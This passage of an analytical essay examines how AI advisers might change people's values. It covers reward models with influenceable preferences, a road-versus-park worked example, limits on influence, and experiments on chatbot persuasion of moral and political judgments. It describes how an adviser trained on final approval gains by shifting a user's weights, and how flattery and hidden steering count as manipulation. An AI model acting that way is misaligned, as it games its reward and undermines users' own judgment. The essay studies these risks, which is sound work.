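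Nobody knows how common each view is. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) collects the opinions of prominent mathematicians, but its sample was hand-picked and is explicitly not an estimate of the community's views. More than 2,600 people have signed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. The declaration's drafters feared that mathematicians would begin to choose questions because machines can answer them, rather than for their significance. That could happen even if no AI system recommended it and nobody was persuaded that such questions matter more.

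A critical essay, also called *The Leiden Declaration*, objects that the recommendations do more to protect the culture of mathematics than its values. The objection is fair to some of them. A mathematician may insist on human authorship because she values it for its own sake, or because human authors have so far been the ones who could answer for mistakes. If hers is the second reason, better checking would remove it, and dropping the custom would be a belief update. OpenAI doesn't treat a proof as the end of the job. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it called its manuscripts a form of "raw research data" that experts still had to turn into understanding.

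### How often do experts agree on what is worth doing?

AI safety research has no equivalent of Lean for judging which projects to pursue. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell which of two research proposals experienced safety researchers prefer. It also measures how much those researchers agree with each other.

Baig and colleagues had an AI model write 135 proposals and asked ten researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after a discussion in pairs. When the researchers worked alone, they agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues then kept the 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher had felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. On these clearer cases, they estimated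 that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best AI model agreed with it 60% of the time.

They analyzed the discussions and attributed 23% of disagreements to different forecasts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21% to different views about importance, tractability and novelty, or how to weigh them. Another 17% arose because one researcher had misread the proposal. These categories are rough, because an AI model sorted the disagreements and a judgment of importance often includes a forecast. Still, at least some of what looks like a clash of values among experts is disagreement about facts, which good advice could reduce.

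Discussion seemed to increase agreement when researchers were strongly confident, but not across all levels of confidence. Overall, agreement with researchers outside the discussing pair was 53% before discussion and 49% after, a difference small enough to be chance. Haste may be part of the reason, since a commenter on the *TASTE* forum post calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion.

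According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the team looked for cases where people agree because the right answer is unclear when they disagree. That is a reasonable way to build a test, but a model with a perfect score would only have shown that it can match the experts on questions they mostly agree about. We would still not know how good its advice is on questions they dispute.

### Is there a moral fact to learn?

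People disagree about whether ethical questions have correct answers. A man who has never thought much about farm animals might discuss them with an AI system for a month and end up believing that a pig's suffering matters as much as a person's.

According to moral realists, some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 62% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards this view. If it is right, the man may have discovered something, much as a Go player discovers that an old corner sequence is bad. But his learning environment would be about as wicked as possible, since nothing will ever happen that shows him or anyone else whether he was right about pigs. A persuasive system that had led him away from the truth could have left him just as sure of himself.

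Other philosophers think that people partly make their own values. Sharon Street, for example, argues that what a person has reason to value depends on what follows from the values she already holds. On her view, the man could still have learned something if, for example, he already believed that suffering is bad wherever it occurs but had never applied this to pigs. But if the conversations changed the values he started from, they also changed the standard for judging his conclusion. It would be as if players came to accept KataGo's evaluation of a position because KataGo had changed how they score the game.

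### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

Even if the man has learned a moral fact, he may not want anything different. David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire, which is a separate state of mind. Some of his opponents reply that wanting something is just believing that it would be good. If they are right, we can't ask whether AI changed a person's moral beliefs *or* her desires, because the two are the same thing.

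The philosopher David Lewis tried to refute this idea in *Desire as Belief* (1988). Let A be the proposition that the council bans cars from the city centre, and let Å be the proposition that such a ban would be good. Let C stand for how strongly a person believes something and V for how much she wants it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The idea Lewis attacked is then

V(A) = C(Å)

and it has to stay true as she learns more about the world. Decision theory already has a rule for V, however. V(A) is the average value of the possibilities in which A is true, weighted by their probability. To keep things simple, say that the ban is worth 1 if it would be good and 0 if it wouldn't, and that she begins by finding these four possibilities equally likely:

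| | The ban would be good | The ban would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| The council bans cars | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The council doesn't ban cars | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Her belief that a ban would be good is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Her desire for the ban is the average over the top row, which is also 1/2, so the equation holds so far.

Now she learns only that the council has not turned down a bad ban, which rules out the bottom right possibility. The other three now have a probability of 1/3 each, so her belief that a ban would be good rises to 2/3. But her desire for the ban is still 1/2, because it is the average over the top row, where the two possibilities remain equally likely. The equation therefore fails, even though she took in the news in the ordinary way. The same can happen with other numbers and other propositions, and Lewis concluded that wanting something can't be the same as believing it good.

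Huw Price replied in 1989 that the idea needs only a small repair. How much she wants the ban should match how likely it is to be good *given that it happens*:

V(A) = C(Å | A)

This is 1/2 both before and after the friend speaks. Lewis replied in a second paper, in 1996, that the repaired version was no longer desire *as* belief, because it describes people who all necessarily want the same thing, for things to turn out well, and who use their beliefs to work out how to get it.

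Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson objected in 2016 to the assumption behind Lewis's proofs that learning A is true never changes how desirable A is. They showed that the assumption is inconsistent with the standard form of the decision theory Lewis used. The simple version, in which things are either good or not, still fails without the assumption, but they found consistent versions with many degrees of goodness.

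Alan Hájek and Philip Pettit had suggested another reply in 2004. What counts as good may depend partly on the state of mind of the person judging, so Å stands for a slightly different proposition after the friend has spoken. Lewis's argument works only if the proposition stays the same. This reply creates a problem for anyone who hopes to extend the lesson of Go to ethics, because if what is good for a person depends on her state of mind, advice that changes her mind can also change the right answer.

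The technical argument rules out the simplest version of the idea but not several others, and those affect how we describe the man and the pigs. If all he ever wanted for its own sake was to do what is good, then his new concern for pigs is like a Go player's new opening, a better means to an old end, and only his beliefs have changed. Michael Smith argued in 1994 that decent people care directly about things like their children or honesty, and that it would be a fault to care about these only because they had turned out to be good. If the man now cares directly about pigs, he has a new final value, and he may have acquired it by learning a fact. We could treat learning and value change as rival explanations in Go, but in ethics the same event may involve both.

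### Making a vague end specific

Henry Richardson describes a third possibility in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). People often begin with an end that is too vague to act on, and deliberate by making it more specific. A couple who want to give their children a good education may decide, after much discussion, that this means a school near home where the children will learn music. The meaning of "good education" didn't already include music, but the couple still have the end they started with, in a more specific form.

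Richardson set conditions on what counts as specifying an end. Anything that satisfies the specific version must also satisfy the original, and the specific version must add relevant detail, such as where, when, how or for whom. Many specifications could meet these conditions, so he held that a person should choose the one that best fits her other ends and commitments.

Tao's essay contains a good example. He begins with the goal of solving as many unsolved problems as possible, then improves it in steps. The next two versions add that mathematicians should verify the solutions and communicate them clearly. In the fourth, the community must digest and accept the solutions, and in the fifth they must become part of the definitive theory of the field. Any result that meets the fifth version is also a solved problem, so most of this is specification in Richardson's sense. But at the fourth step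 Tao drops the words "as many as possible". This also revises the goal, because adding detail to a demand for the most solutions can't turn it into a demand for something else. A program that proved ten thousand theorems nobody read would do very well by the first version but contribute nothing by the fifth.

The housing minister with no settled c could also specify her ends, for example by deciding that "protecting the countryside" means protecting land that people can walk to, so that a remote field counts for little. If an AI system suggested this and she recognized it as what she had cared about, it would be odd to say that the system had replaced her values. But she would have done more than learn a fact about them, because she might just as readily have recognized protecting the best farmland as what she had cared about. Whoever proposes the first plausible specification therefore has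 some influence over which one she adopts, even if all the advice is true.

### Trust without understanding

Kissinger's defenders have another argument from Go that doesn't depend on whether anyone's values changed there. The players who copied AI's openings were among the world's best judges of a Go position, and they trained on moves whose reasons they couldn't see. If experts will defer to a machine on their own subject, people who are much less able to check its advice might defer even more.

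The obvious reply is that Go programs had earned that trust by winning. We can put a rough number on what such a record is worth. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that an adviser is good, and right nine times in ten, or that it is only guessing and right half the time. If she then checks ten of its recommendations and finds them all right, the odds that it is good rise from 1 to 1 to

(0.9 / 0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 357 to 1

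If she can't check the recommendations, the odds stay at 1 to 1, no matter how many she receives or how well written they are. She can't check recommendations from an adviser on how to weigh farmland against homes, because nobody has ever seen that adviser win or lose.

Mathematicians didn't even need to trust the adviser to accept the Riemann proof. Nobody has read all 17 million lines of it, so their confidence rests on the programs that checked it, two of which come with a formal proof that they cannot accept an invalid proof. When a question has a checkable answer, people can use the work of a system they don't understand without having to trust it.

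The reply shows that deference was reasonable in Go and would be less reasonable on contested questions, but not that people will defer less on those questions. They may not distinguish what a system has proved good at from what it hasn't, and a system that has settled the Riemann hypothesis is likely to sound authoritative about farmland. Go players could also resist. Shin Jin-seo rejects some of KataGo's recommendations and can find out by playing whether he was right to, whereas the minister can't test the system's weights that way.

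Advice doesn't usually separate forecasts from weights. A system with an excellent record of predicting how many homes a plan will produce may simply recommend plan B. That recommendation depends on some figure for c, so a minister who accepts it because the forecasts have always been good also accepts that figure, possibly without knowing it exists.

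## How can advice change the objective it is meant to serve?

A Go player who reviews a game with KataGo may decide that her favourite opening is bad, or even that she cares less about winning than she thought, but the review doesn't change what counts as a win.

Advice on a contested question has no win condition. A user who asks an AI system for such advice judges the answer by what she wants, and the answer may have changed what she wants. The system can therefore gain her approval by giving better advice or by changing her standard for good advice, and her approval alone doesn't show which it did.

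### Preferences that the adviser can change

Engineers often describe a task for an AI system as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a transition function and a reward function. In Go, the states are positions and the actions are moves. The transition function gives the probability of each next position, and the reward function scores the result. Moves change the position but never the reward function.

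Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, added a fifth part, a parameter θ that stands for the person's state of mind, and let the AI's actions change it. The transition function becomes

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that, if the AI takes action a when the world is in state s and the person is in state of mind θ, the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′. Each θ has its own reward function, so the person may rate the same event differently after her state of mind changes. The model doesn't specify which rating should count.

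Carroll and colleagues let θ include beliefs and moods as well as values, because methods that use behaviour to infer what people want can't reliably separate the three. A change in θ could therefore be a belief update, a value change or both. Go openings posed the same problem. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) uses separate variables for beliefs and preferences, though a real system would have to infer both.

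### A road or a park

The following example is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A town councillor must decide what to build on a strip of land, and she scores each project from 0 to 10 on two effects:

| | Growth | Clean air |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 10 | 2 |
| Park | 4 | 9 |

If she gives growth a weight of w and clean air the rest, the projects are worth

road = 10w + 2(1 − w)

park = 4w + 9(1 − w)

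At first her w is 0.4, so the park wins by 7.0 to 5.2. After some weeks of conversation with an AI adviser, her w is 0.7, and the road wins by 7.6 to 5.5. The result changed because her values changed, not because she learned anything new about roads or parks, since the scores in the table are the same.

Suppose the developers trained the adviser to maximise her final rating. If it leaves her weight unchanged and recommends the park, it gets 7.0. If it raises her weight and recommends the road, it gets 7.6, although the road is worth only 5.2 by her original weights. Training therefore favours raising the weight, even if nobody tells the system to promote roads.

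The 7.6 comes from her new weights and the 7.0 from her old ones, so we can't say she is 0.6 points better off, either. The two scores can't be compared any more than marks from two examiners with different standards.

An adviser that could move her weight on growth equally far in the other direction would get an even higher rating. At a weight of 0.1, she would rate the park at 8.5. She would hardly care about growth any more, but anyone who checked only the recommendation would find nothing wrong, because she would build the park she had originally wanted. The adviser's best possible rating is lowest, about 6.3, when her weight is near 0.54 and the projects tie. It rises to 9 if she cares only about air and 10 if she cares only about growth. With any list of projects scored this way, the highest rating comes at one extreme or the other, because people who care about only one thing are easier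 to please. Training on approval could therefore narrow people's values, much as Kissinger feared or as value capture does, even without a single number for people to chase.

Carroll and colleagues compare scoring by final approval to a common way of training chatbots, in which people rate finished answers and the system learns to produce highly rated ones. The comparison depends on simplifying assumptions, but it helps explain why such systems flatter people. Approval is also a weak safeguard in practice. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found in *Who's in Charge?* that users gave above-average approval to conversations that risked distorting their judgment.

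### Which preferences should count?

Developers could score the adviser in other ways. Carroll and colleagues compared eight, and the example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose the councillor rates the project once a year, and her weight changes after the first rating:

| How the adviser is scored | Park, weight stays at 0.4 | Road, weight rises to 0.7 | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| By her initial weights | 7.0 | 5.2 | Park |
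| By her final weights | 7.0 | 7.6 | Road |
| By her weights each year, over 3 years | 21.0 | 20.4 | Park |
| By her weights each year, over 10 years | 70.0 | 73.6 | Road |

With yearly ratings, changing her values lowers the adviser's rating in the first year but raises it in later years. The two plans have equal total ratings after four years, and the plan that changes her values is ahead from the fifth. Carroll and colleagues proved a general version of this for simple cases with two states of mind and an irreversible change between them. If the average rating after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that looks far enough ahead will always do best by making the change.

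Having the system plan less far ahead removes that incentive but can create others. A misleading headline gets a click today but reduces trust in the website tomorrow, so a system that optimizes only for today's results will choose it.

Serving people's initial preferences can keep them from changing, though it seems the safer choice. Carroll and colleagues imagine a man who starts therapy with a chatbot while he still approves of his unhealthy habits of thought. If the developers train the chatbot on what he approves of at the start, it will encourage those habits even if he would later have questioned them. Serving initial preferences can also change a person. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it, so a system that serves his ambition will turn him into someone who no longer shares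 it.

Carroll and colleagues also tried a cautious rule under which the system may act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing, in every state of mind they could reach. If the councillor would have built the park without any adviser, the rule excludes the road, because it scores lower than the park under her original weights. If the land would otherwise have stayed a wasteland worth 3 on both counts, the rule allows both the road and the park but provides no way to choose between them. Carroll and colleagues concede that in many settings the rule would allow the system only to do nothing.

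Tan and colleagues consider a related incentive. A system rewarded across many requests could gain by persuading people to ask for things that are easier to deliver. They suggest building systems that rank outcomes under a given instruction but don't rank outcomes under different instructions against each other, so that the systems gain nothing by changing the instruction. They admit that nobody yet knows how to do this at scale.

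Carroll and colleagues proved that once developers choose a rule for scoring the whole history of an interaction, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process again. The rule is in effect a win condition, and the system can optimize for it alone, as AlphaGo did for winning. But the mathematics doesn't determine which rule developers should choose.

### Influence without an incentive

Suppose the developers fix all this, so that the adviser gains nothing by changing the councillor's weight. It could still change it.

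Advice can change the objective through the options it lists. Suppose a tram line would score 8 for growth and 7 for clean air. It would beat both other projects at any weight between about 0.33 and 0.71, so she would choose it at either 0.4 or 0.7. If the adviser leaves out the tram, perhaps because few towns in its training data had one, she has to choose between growth and clean air unnecessarily.

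That decision can affect what she wants next. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. A councillor who only slightly prefers the road may therefore become more attached to growth after choosing it. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) also describes how preferences and behaviour shape each other.

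The adviser may then treat her choice as evidence of what she always wanted. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies, so repeated choices don't prove a fixed preference. If she asks for another road plan and the adviser learns to put roads first, she will see fewer plans for parks, even though both behaved reasonably at each step.

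What the adviser measures, and how often, matters too. If it reports growth every month and air quality once a year, she will have twelve times as many occasions to think about growth. The wording of a question can also influence her. Kanwal and Tran mention the well-known finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the two contain the same information. Their model therefore separates the AI's actions from the way the designers present information and ask for answers. If the monthly growth reports are causing the problem, retraining the AI won't fix it.

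Accurate advice can still have this kind of influence. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) argues that answers with a commercial purpose can be factually correct and balanced and still steer people towards a product. The paper distinguishes influencing someone's present choice from changing their later preferences.

A small influence becomes important when many people get the same advice. Imagine a thousand towns with the same choice, whose weights on growth are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7. About 40% have a weight above 0.54 and build the road. If one popular adviser raises every town's weight by 0.05, about 53% build it, which is now a majority, though each council would probably not notice the change in its own weight. A human consultant with the same bias would have affected only a handful of towns.

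Advice can also keep people's values from changing. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled a population in which everyone has a personal assistant that builds up a picture of its user's values and pulls the user towards that picture. Leaving out random changes and the influence of neighbours, their equations for one value are

change in V = α(M − V) + k(E − V)

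change in M = λ(V − M)

V is what the user values, M is the assistant's picture of it, and E is what would suit current conditions. The assistant's pull is α, the user's own rate of learning is k, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture. If conditions move at a steady speed v, the user ends up trailing behind them by

E − V = (v/k)(1 + α/λ)

Without the assistant, the gap would be v/k. With an invented pull of 0.2 and update rate of 0.05, the gap is five times as large. The assistant holds her back only because it faithfully follows an outdated picture of her. If it updated that picture completely at every step, the gap would be just 1.2 times v/k.

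The model assumes that some set of values suits the conditions best, which is what people dispute about roads and parks. It also doesn't show how strong the pull is in real life. But it does show that an adviser can do harm by preventing a change in values, even when it has no incentive to prevent one.

### When is influence legitimate?

Carroll and colleagues describe two people whose cases look identical in their model. Bob uses a recommendation system that could show him conspiracy theories. He normally rates being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10, but if he became a believer, those ratings would change to 100 and −100. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates being nudged at −100 and being left alone at 10, but once energized, she would also change those ratings to 100 and −100.

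Most people would side with Bob as he was before the change and Diana as she was after it. A rule based only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike, so we need other information, such as how each change came about.

Nora Ammann calls this the value change problem. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones, and Ammann's 2023 workshop abstract, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, makes the same case. Ammann judges a change by its process, because someone whose values have changed will also judge the result differently. In Ammann's view, a change is more legitimate the more a person directs it and the more easily she can stop or redirect it. This seems right for a councillor who decides to spend a month studying why young people leave her town. It is harder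 to apply to the monthly growth chart, which doesn't coerce her but affects her without her knowledge, so she can't direct the change.

Franklin and colleagues also consider a person's own views about how her preferences change. People have preferences about which preferences to have and how they acquire them. The councillor might be glad to care more about growth, since her town is poor, but object to an adviser that used flattery to bring about the change. Franklin and colleagues distinguish permissible change from manipulation, drawing on the idea that influence is manipulative if it bypasses a person's capacity to reflect. But advice can alter these higher preferences too. The councillor could write hers down in advance, though her earlier self would then be controlling her later one, as in Charlie's therapy.

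Sharma and colleagues use a case like the councillor's, in which someone must decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system could give him false beliefs about the forest. It could pressure him, without his noticing, into thinking that economic needs should come first. Or it could draft a public comment for him that doesn't express what he thinks. In the second case his facts are right, but Sharma and colleagues would call his value judgment inauthentic, because they think each person must discover their own values.

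Kanwal and Tran think instead that people construct many of their preferences through interaction with other people and with tools. If so, a judgment may have no earlier value to be true to. A councillor who had never weighed growth against air quality before she met the adviser has no earlier, authentic weight to go back to. Her new weight could still be authentic in another sense, for example if she would stand by it knowing how she came to hold it.

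Tan and colleagues distinguish changes caused by better information from what they call genuine value change. If the councillor changes her mind because she has learned how bad the town's air is, an assistant can aim at what she would want if she knew more. That aim doesn't help if the weight she gives clean air changes without new information, because neither the old weight nor the new one is better informed. They therefore propose judging the assistant by the standards of its role. A good assistant doesn't pretend to know the answer to a hard choice, and it lets a person's values grow through exploration and reflection without manipulating or restricting them.

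Such an assistant might tell the councillor that the park is better if her weight on growth is below 0.54 and the road is better if it is above, and let her choose the weight. That would be better advice than a bare recommendation, but it would still depend on someone having chosen which two projects and which two effects to compare. Tan and colleagues also leave society to decide which ways of changing someone are acceptable, much as it decides what a good doctor may do. This is reasonable, but it leaves the hardest cases undecided.

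### How much influence, and compared with what?

Kanwal and Tran propose limiting the *amount* of influence. They compare a person's expected preferences under the AI system with her expected preferences under a baseline, and write Δ(t) for the gap between them at time t. A system must satisfy two conditions:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every time t

B is a budget for influence over the whole period, and δ_max is a limit that applies at every step.

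Suppose the councillor's weight would have stayed at 0.4 without the adviser, but the adviser raises it by 0.05 a month until it reaches 0.7. The monthly gaps between her actual weight and 0.4 grow from 0.05 to 0.30 over six months and add up to 1.05. If her weight then stays at 0.7 for the rest of the year, each month adds another 0.30, bringing the total to 2.85. A lasting change therefore keeps using up the budget after the adviser has stopped influencing her.

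Kanwal and Tran intended δ_max to limit the speed of change, but the formula limits the size of the gap. With δ_max set at 0.1, the adviser could never move her from 0.4 to 0.7, even over thirty years. This would prevent slow manipulation, but also slow education. To limit only speed, the formula would have to compare each month's gap with the previous month's. They present the scheme as a sketch and do not specify a value for either limit.

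The choice of baseline matters more. The table shows how much influence two advisers would have by the end of the year, depending on what we compare them with:

| Baseline | Weight on growth under the baseline | Gap if the adviser leaves her at 0.4 | Gap if the adviser takes her to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to persuade her | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A campaign by road builders persuades her | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
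| A human tutor discusses the issue with her | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

If the campaign is the baseline, an adviser that helps her see through the road builders' claims counts as influencing her a lot, while one that repeats them counts as not influencing her at all. Kanwal and Tran accept that no intervention is an inadequate baseline for people already on a harmful path, such as addiction. For education, they suggest a human tutor as the baseline, but someone has to pick the tutor, and another tutor might have taken her to 0.3.

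So a limit on the amount of influence can't replace a judgment about which kinds are acceptable. Kanwal and Tran also include other conditions. The system shouldn't increase factual errors that affect what people want, which would rule out repeating the campaign's false claims but not its appeals to civic pride. It should avoid setting people's short-term wants against their longer-term commitments, and should keep their options open when the system is uncertain about what they want. People should also be able to look back on the interaction without much regret. A councillor whose weight is now 0.7 won't regret the road, so this last condition has the same weakness as scoring by final approval.

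### Good teachers change values too

One objection to all these limits is that we praise people for this kind of influence. A good literature teacher gets pupils to love books they would once have found dull, and a Go teacher may teach a child who only wants to win to enjoy a well-played loss. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools deliberately teach fairness and tolerance. Carroll and colleagues note that influencing people for the better may be the main purpose of an educational or therapeutic AI system.

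The objection defeats any rule that would keep people's values as they are, but it doesn't show that an AI adviser's influence is as acceptable as a teacher's. A pupil has several teachers, usually gets new ones every few years, and has parents and classmates who disagree with them. One AI adviser might talk to the same person every day for decades, and to millions of others, and its developers could change what it tells all of them overnight. Parents and governments argue fiercely even about what schools should teach, partly because children can't yet judge how the teaching is changing them.

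One test that applies equally to teachers and AI systems is to tell people how they were influenced and see whether the change lasts. Suppose the councillor learns that she saw growth figures every month and air figures once a year. The adviser's influence looks more like teaching if she then studies the air figures properly and still gives growth a weight of 0.7, and more like manipulation if she goes back to 0.4. But an illegitimate change can also pass this test. Once Bob believed the conspiracy theories, he would be glad to learn how he had found them, so telling him would not undo the change.

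The test also requires knowing that the advice changed her weight. Nobody can observe the weight that one councillor would have had without her adviser. In a large group, researchers can estimate the average effect of advice by giving it to a randomly chosen subset and comparing them with the rest.

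## What do studies of AI advice show about beliefs and values?

Researchers have run many randomized experiments of this kind with chatbots, and in most of them people's answers moved towards the chatbot's position. The experiments differ in what they asked. A researcher could measure a factual belief by asking the councillor how polluted her town is, or an attitude to a policy by asking whether she supports the road. Asking whether a neighbouring council was wrong to build one would measure her judgment of a case. To measure how she weighs her goals, the researcher would have to tell her what each project does and ask how much growth she would give up for cleaner air. Only answers to that last question give direct evidence of value change, and few studies have asked anything like it.

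The results are easiest to interpret for factual beliefs. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an average across nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. Someone who stops believing in a conspiracy has changed her mind about what happened, but what she wants may not have changed.

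### Fifty-three people and eight misdeeds

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim about values. The participants, 53 young adults recruited through the University of Hong Kong, judged eight one-sentence descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting his relative despite her poor performance, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. They rated how immoral each was, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), and how much punishment the person deserved.

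In each of eight rounds, participants rated a scenario, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the scenario again. In four rounds the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to change the rating. In the other four it talked about something else, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight scenarios once more.

The first rating determined what the chatbot argued. If it was above 5, the chatbot tried to make the participant more lenient, and if it was below 5, stricter. A rating of exactly 5 sent it in a random direction. The average ratings of immorality were:

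| | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The strictness row has fewer people because the other 21 had not rated any of their four target scenarios below 5. Both shifts were statistically significant and were still there after two weeks. Teng and colleagues wrote that the effects grew stronger over those two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were small enough to be due to chance.

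Punishment ratings changed much less. Right after the conversations they had moved slightly in the direction the chatbot argued for, but two weeks later they did not differ overall from those in the control scenarios. People whom the chatbot had urged to be stricter did still want more punishment at the follow-up, 4.25 compared with 3.23 at the start. Someone who had come to care less about favouritism would presumably also want to punish it less, so the weak result counts a little against a deep change in values, and equally against the idea that participants had thought of a good excuse for the manager. Teng and colleagues point out that they told the chatbot to try to change the immorality ratings, and that punishment is a separate kind of judgment.

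They also concluded that participants were unaware of the influence, since participants found the persuasive chatbot and the chatty one equally likable and convincing. But people can find a chatbot likable and convincing while knowing that it is trying to persuade them. Asking participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have been a better test.

### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

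The chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way by themselves. A participant who gives the teacher an 8 may be in a severe mood, or may have pictured a heavy ruler. Ask her again on another day and her answer will probably be closer to average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and in its simplest form

expected second rating = m + r(x − m)

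where x is the first rating, m is the average rating, and r is how well repeated ratings agree, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly.

If m is 5.5, close to the control average, and r is 0.66, ratings that began at 7.48 would fall to 6.81 two weeks later with no chatbot involved, which would account for the whole lenient shift. The strict shift is harder to explain this way. With the same r, ratings of 3.19 would rise only to about 3.98, and r would have to be as low as 0.36 for them to reach 4.67. We don't know the true r for these scenarios, but 0.66 would not be surprising for a single rating of a single sentence.

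The stable control average doesn't rule this out, because if every rating moved towards the middle, falls in the high ratings would roughly offset rises in the low ones. The study's overall index of persuasion has a similar flaw. It counts movement in the chatbot's direction as positive for target scenarios, but for control scenarios it counts every rise as positive and every fall as negative. Regression would therefore raise the target figure and largely cancel out in the control figure.

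Teng and colleagues addressed this with a supplementary analysis that separated control scenarios rated above 5 from those rated below 5. Neither group's ratings changed significantly in the few minutes between the first and second rating, but ratings of the scenarios the chatbot had argued about did. This is fairly good evidence that the conversations had an immediate effect. It doesn't show that the chatbot's arguments were responsible, since participants in the control rounds never discussed the scenario. Talking about the teacher for five minutes with someone who had no agenda might also have softened an extreme opinion.

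The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. By the follow-up, ratings of the control scenarios that started above 5 had fallen significantly, which Teng and colleagues attribute to regression to the mean. Ratings of the scenarios where the chatbot had argued for leniency stayed about the same, and the researchers took this as a sign that persuasion had lasted. But if only the control ratings fell, the gap between the two groups shrank. Measuring how much of the gap remained would require comparing the change from first rating to last in both groups, and the supplement reports no such test. Where the chatbot had argued for strictness, the analysis had only about 20 people, and the later changes in the two groups did not differ significantly. A lasting effect is more plausible there because the original shift was larger.

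Choosing the chatbot's direction at random would have avoided most of this problem. Among participants who had rated the teacher 7, some would have heard arguments for leniency and others for strictness. Regression to the mean would have affected both groups equally, so any difference between them would have come from what the chatbot argued.

### What a one-sentence case leaves out

Even a real and lasting shift in these ratings might not be a change in values. One scenario describes a judge who takes on a criminal case although he is friends with the defendant. A participant might rate this 8 if the judge kept the friendship secret and 4 if he told both sides and they agreed to let him continue. The sentence leaves this open. If she thinks there is a 75% chance that he kept it secret, her rating might be

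0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7

After a conversation about how little she knows, she might lower that chance to 50%, and her rating would fall to 6. That drop is twice the average immediate shift towards leniency, even though her disapproval of secrecy would not have changed.

The chatbot's instructions, which Teng and colleagues published, make this explanation quite likely. To produce leniency, the chatbot had to bring up things like the person's motives, pressure from the situation, missing information and whether the consequences could be reversed. To produce strictness, it had to bring up foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences, the duties of the person's role and how many people the act affected. Most of these concern what happened or what will happen. Some, such as duties, could affect how a participant weighs one consideration against another, but we can't tell from the ratings which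 arguments influenced participants.

Other researchers have used cases that specify more of the details. In the best-known pair of dilemmas, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley, in one case by diverting it towards one person and in the other by pushing one person off a footbridge. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that after a chatbot's counterarguments, 32% of participants reversed their judgment about diverting the trolley and 37% reversed their judgment about the footbridge. The dilemmas state how many people would die, so imagined details are a less likely explanation for these reversals. Still, someone can give in to an argument about the footbridge without weighing lives and rules differently in other cases, and some people will change their answer just because they were asked twice.

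People may also defer to the chatbot. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that advice on a moral dilemma influenced people even when it gave no argument, and suggested that people facing a hard choice welcome any advice that spares them from deciding. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), however, unexplained recommendations influenced people less than explained ones, which had about as much influence as pressure from other people. People who follow advice without reasons may be like the Go players who copied moves they didn't understand.

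### Political persuasion seems to work mostly through facts

The largest experiments measured attitudes to policies. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

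The researchers told the models to use different persuasive strategies, and comparing the results gives some indirect evidence about what changed. A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on average, while one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of values the listener already holds, did worse than the simple instruction. Across strategies, models were also more persuasive when they made more factual claims, by about 0.3 points per extra claim.

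We would expect this pattern if people mainly changed their minds because they learned new things, or thought they had. But Hackenburg and colleagues measured support for policies, which can also shift when a long list of facts changes how much someone values a goal. A councillor who hears twenty true statements about air pollution may learn more about it and also come to think it matters more.

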